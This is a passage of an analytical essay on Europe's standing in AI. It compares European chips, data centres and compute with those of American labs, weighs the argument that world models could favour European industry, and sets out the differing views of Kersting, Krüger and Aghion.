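Europe is weakest in chips, even though the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. TUM (2026) announced the EU's first AI chip in 7-nanometre technology. Hussam Amrouch designed it to TSMC's standards, and it should go into production in Dresden in 2028. Nvidia was already selling a 7-nanometre AI chip in 2020. TUM's *Greater Technological Autonomy Through New AI Chips* (2026) reports that Amrouch followed in December with a design that packs several small chips closely together. Both designs process data locally instead of in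 the cloud, which is useful in a robot or a medical device, but they don't replace the chips that train large models.

Europe can build and run data centres itself, but it fills them with American chips. On 19 October 2026 the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia, reportedly worth at least €100 million, to bring more of the company's chips to Germany. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, called the plan sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. Chips already in Germany would probably keep working if Washington stopped exports, but they would be out of date within a few years. Germany's expensive electricity is another weakness. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer recommend cheap, reliable power for AI data centres and faster planning and permits.

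Europe has Mistral and a few specialised model developers, such as the image-generation company Black Forest Labs. Otherwise, European companies use American models or run Chinese open-weight ones on their own computers. A company can keep using an open-weight model it has already downloaded, but the developer can stop releasing new ones. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the European Commission now favours industrial applications over developing highly capable models of its own. The Commission still supports frontier research, though. In November it selected the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, which includes MCML, to pilot a research institute spread over several countries (MCML, 2026).

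Europe is strongest in applications. The German government wants them to become a standard part of industry by 2030, according to *Reiche* (2026). But American suppliers are involved here too. Siemens, for example, is working with Nvidia to develop what it calls an Industrial AI Operating System.

Ownership matters because a data centre in Frankfurt can still belong to an American company. Ströbele Romero reports that the EU's plans for sovereign clouds do not fully exclude such companies. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe* warns that broad support for cloud computing would probably benefit the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud providers, because the market's incentives already centre on them. Public money meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies could therefore increase it.

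Cremers' forecast about world models concerns models and applications. He has no recorded proposals on chips, data centres or ownership.

### How much compute Europe has

The EU has about 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States nearly 75%, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI cited in the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*. The two economies are broadly similar in size.

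The gap between Germany's largest facilities and a single American frontier lab is wider. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have well over a million AI chips online by the end of that year. It has presumably added many more since.

| System | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich (Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia) | Nearly 10,000 | Open since February 2026 |
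| JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 | Running since 2025 |
| Blue Lion, Garching near Munich | No public count | Planned for 2027 |
| One EU "gigafactory" | At least 100,000 | Call for bids opened in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Over 1,000,000 | Altman's forecast for the end of 2025 |

OpenAI therefore has at least 100 times as many chips as the Munich cloud and about 40 times as many as JUPITER. These ratios are rough because the chips differ. JUPITER has more than twice as many chips as the Munich cloud, but its chips are an older type, so the two systems are about equally fast at training.

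An Nvidia B200 chip can do about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. If all 10,000 chips in Munich were B200s working on a single model, they would manage about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The Munich cloud could train GPT-4 in under a month, but Grok 4 would take about 21 months and would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

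Even this is optimistic. Some of the Munich chips are a weaker type, and the cloud exists to serve industrial customers, who would be unlikely to give it up for two years. JUPITER and Blue Lion serve scientists in many fields. A frontier lab also runs many experiments before the final training run and needs more chips to serve its users. But the same facilities are large enough to adapt existing models or train smaller ones, including models for robots, and that is most of what German companies want.

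A gigafactory would come closer. Binnig, Peters and colleagues estimated in *Cybernation Deutschland* (2025) that one would cost €3 billion to €5 billion, or €30,000 to €50,000 per chip, which is probably too low for the newest chips. The EU was inviting bids for seven, according to Euronews' *EU startet Ausschreibung für 7 KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). By the 2025 estimate, all seven would cost €21 billion to €35 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about that much in data centres every two or three weeks in 2026, or $650 billion over the year, according to DW's *AI* (2026).

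Building the gigafactories wouldn't guarantee that anyone trains frontier models in them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built For Purpose?* argues that the plans should give more weight to demand. The worry is reasonable because Europe has so few companies that train large models, though more might exist if compute had been easier to get.

Germany also has a programme meant to create such companies. Next Frontier AI, run by the federal innovation agency SPRIND, offers about €125 million to several competing teams. Binnig and colleagues estimate that training one large model costs between €30 million and several hundred million euros, so the whole programme might pay for one or two serious attempts. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses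 widen* (2026). Its costs for the quarter were therefore about $21 billion, or more than the programme's entire budget each day.

Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-invented the transformer design behind today's language models, wants to build a European AI and thinks it would cost €50 billion (*KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen*, 2026). That is 400 times the budget of the Next Frontier AI programme. The programme makes sense as a way to find promising teams, but somebody else would have to pay for their compute.

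### The case for world models

Cremers expects the next breakthrough to come from world models, which differ from language models in what they learn to predict. A language model mainly predicts the next word in a text. A world model typically takes the present state of the environment, s, and an action, a, and estimates the next state:

s(t+1) ≈ f(s(t), a(t))

A robot can use such a model to predict the results of several actions before it moves, then carry out the best one. If the model predicts that a cup will tip over, the robot can choose a different grip.

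MCML's account of the Everlast AI interview doesn't include a view from Cremers on whether this would favour Europe, but Thomas Saueressig of the German software company SAP told DW that Europe could use AI in the physical world to take its manufacturing "to the next level". Europe has carmakers, machine builders and robotics companies that could test and buy the technology. If the next generation of AI depends on these companies' knowledge, Europe's weakness in chatbots will matter less.

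The argument depends partly on data. Developers could train language models on the internet, but no comparable collection of data exists for robots. DW reported that Germany's *Mittelstand* has years of specialised data on production, logistics and machines. Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), thinks Europe's industrial data will be critical for the next AI models for the physical world, according to DFKI's *Europe’s best chance for AI leadership*.

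Much of this data is probably the wrong kind, because a robot can't learn to pick up a part from a log of a machine's temperature and output. Three-dimensional scans are more useful. Dina (2026) reported in *NavVis raised €73.7M to build the spatial data layer* that the Munich company NavVis has scanned over a billion square metres of industrial space for customers such as BMW, Volkswagen and Siemens. But NavVis's customers also include Toyota, so this isn't a purely European advantage. Factory owners may also refuse to share their data. Krüger himself told DW that Germany first needs an infrastructure "trustworthy enough for companies to hand over their data".

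Competitors can also make new data. Maxinsights raised $30 million to turn footage of 5,000 contractors doing chores into training data for robots (Dina, 2026). Similarly, TUM announced in October that around 100 humanoid and service robots are learning skills in 48 training cells in Munich (TUM, 2026). These projects cost little compared with a data centre for frontier models. American labs could easily afford such data too, so Europe's head start may not last long.

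American labs are already working on robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running the lab's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The trial was only a proof of concept, but it is awkward for the argument that customers like Mercedes give Europe an advantage. A strong car industry helps European AI companies only if carmakers buy from them, and Mercedes tested an American company's models.

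Another result from November bears on whether the breakthrough will come from world models at all. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A robot that failed 39 times in 100 would be useless in a factory, and a simulation leaves out many real-world difficulties. Still, the result is surprisingly good for a model not built specifically for robots.

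It also makes Cremers' forecast harder to test. A language model that can steer a humanoid may have learned to predict some of the effects of its actions, which would make it partly a world model. If companies add more video and robot data to their general models, the next breakthrough could be both a world model and a new version of ChatGPT. Cremers would then be right about the technology, but the same American companies would be ahead.

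SE3, which gives Cremers a financial interest in the forecast, already pairs conventional vision software with a language model in its spatial AI, which maps and interprets its surroundings in three dimensions. This supports the claim that language models need a separate component to deal with physical space, which is more modest than the claim he made to Everlast AI. The pairing also means that SE3 benefits when chatbots improve.

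Yann LeCun's Paris company AMI Labs, which works on world models, raised about $1 billion in 2026, a large sum for a European start-up. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shares the view that world models will matter more than language models. But training on video takes a great deal of compute, so Europe would still need chips and data centres if it focused on world models.

### Kersting, Krüger and Aghion

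Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, is more optimistic about Europe's position than most. He told Lüber (2025), in the interview *We are at the very forefront of research*, that Europe trained excellent people and was better than the US and China at turning AI into concrete applications. He thought Europe had enough money to compete at scale but had lacked the will, and he conceded that it still lacked efficient infrastructure for training models. He said European developers had around half a billion euros to spend, while the big American ones had tens of billions.

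Kersting also thought that small, specialised models could often do the work of large ones. He may be right, but he was an early investor in Aleph Alpha, a German company that had turned to such models. His evidence that Europe was ahead in applications was a few successful companies, and the US has many too.

Krüger puts more emphasis on time. In autumn 2025 he said that Germany could still catch up with the US but didn't have long (Saarland University, 2025). In a keynote at the Rise of AI Conference in Berlin, he called for more infrastructure at every level and better ways of turning research into products, DFKI reported.

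Philippe Aghion, a French economist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on innovation and growth, focuses more on how Europe funds new ideas. At the Brussels Economic Forum in May 2026, he told DW that Europe needed more long-term research funding, more venture capital and more pension funds. He also wants a Franco-German version of DARPA, the American defence agency that helped create the internet. In his column *Europe is falling behind, can it pick up the pace*, he adds that differing national rules limit the market a European start-up can reach at first.

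These proposals are mostly compatible. A country can build data centres and reform its pension system at the same time, and *Cybernation Deutschland* lists both Kersting and Krüger among its co-authors. The main disagreement is over whether Europe needs its own frontier models.

Binnig and colleagues say that it does, arguing that whoever controls these models can raise prices, restrict access or build foreign values into software that German courts and schools use. They explicitly reject settling for niches such as adapting other people's models. Aghion would rather Europe developed specialised AI in areas where it is already strong, such as health, where he thinks it has much better data than the US. DW's article says that catching up in language models may be impossible, though it isn't clear whether that is Aghion's opinion or the reporter's. The Science Media Center's summary of comments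 by Glauner and colleagues also says Europe's best chance is in specific applications.

Kersting's position in this dispute is unclear. In March 2025 he defended the strategy of building smaller models, but six months later he put his name to a paper that called for frontier models. He might reply that Europe needs both. There is a similar tension over regulation. Kersting told Lüber that demand for well-regulated AI would grow, and Aghion also thinks that rules could make European AI more attractive. But *Cybernation Deutschland* points out that similar rules in other areas of IT did little for European companies. The paper's argument is stronger because it is based on what has already happened, while Kersting and Aghion are predicting what customers will want.

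The second disagreement is about speed. Pension reform and long-term research grants take many years to produce companies. Binnig and colleagues put the development cycle of AI models at 12 to 18 months. They wanted a public-private partnership for German gigafactories by mid-2026 and a national strategy by the end of the year. That strategy was still pending in May, according to MCML's *Germany's AI Strategy* (2026), and the EU didn't invite bids for gigafactories until the end of July. If Krüger was right about how little time Germany had, much of that time has passed. Aghion's proposals would come too late for the current generation of models but could still help with the next.

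Cremers' forecast that world models will be the next breakthrough fits most easily with Aghion's advice to build on existing strengths. But someone who shares that forecast could just as well want Europe to build the leading world models, which would require the data centres Krüger is asking for.
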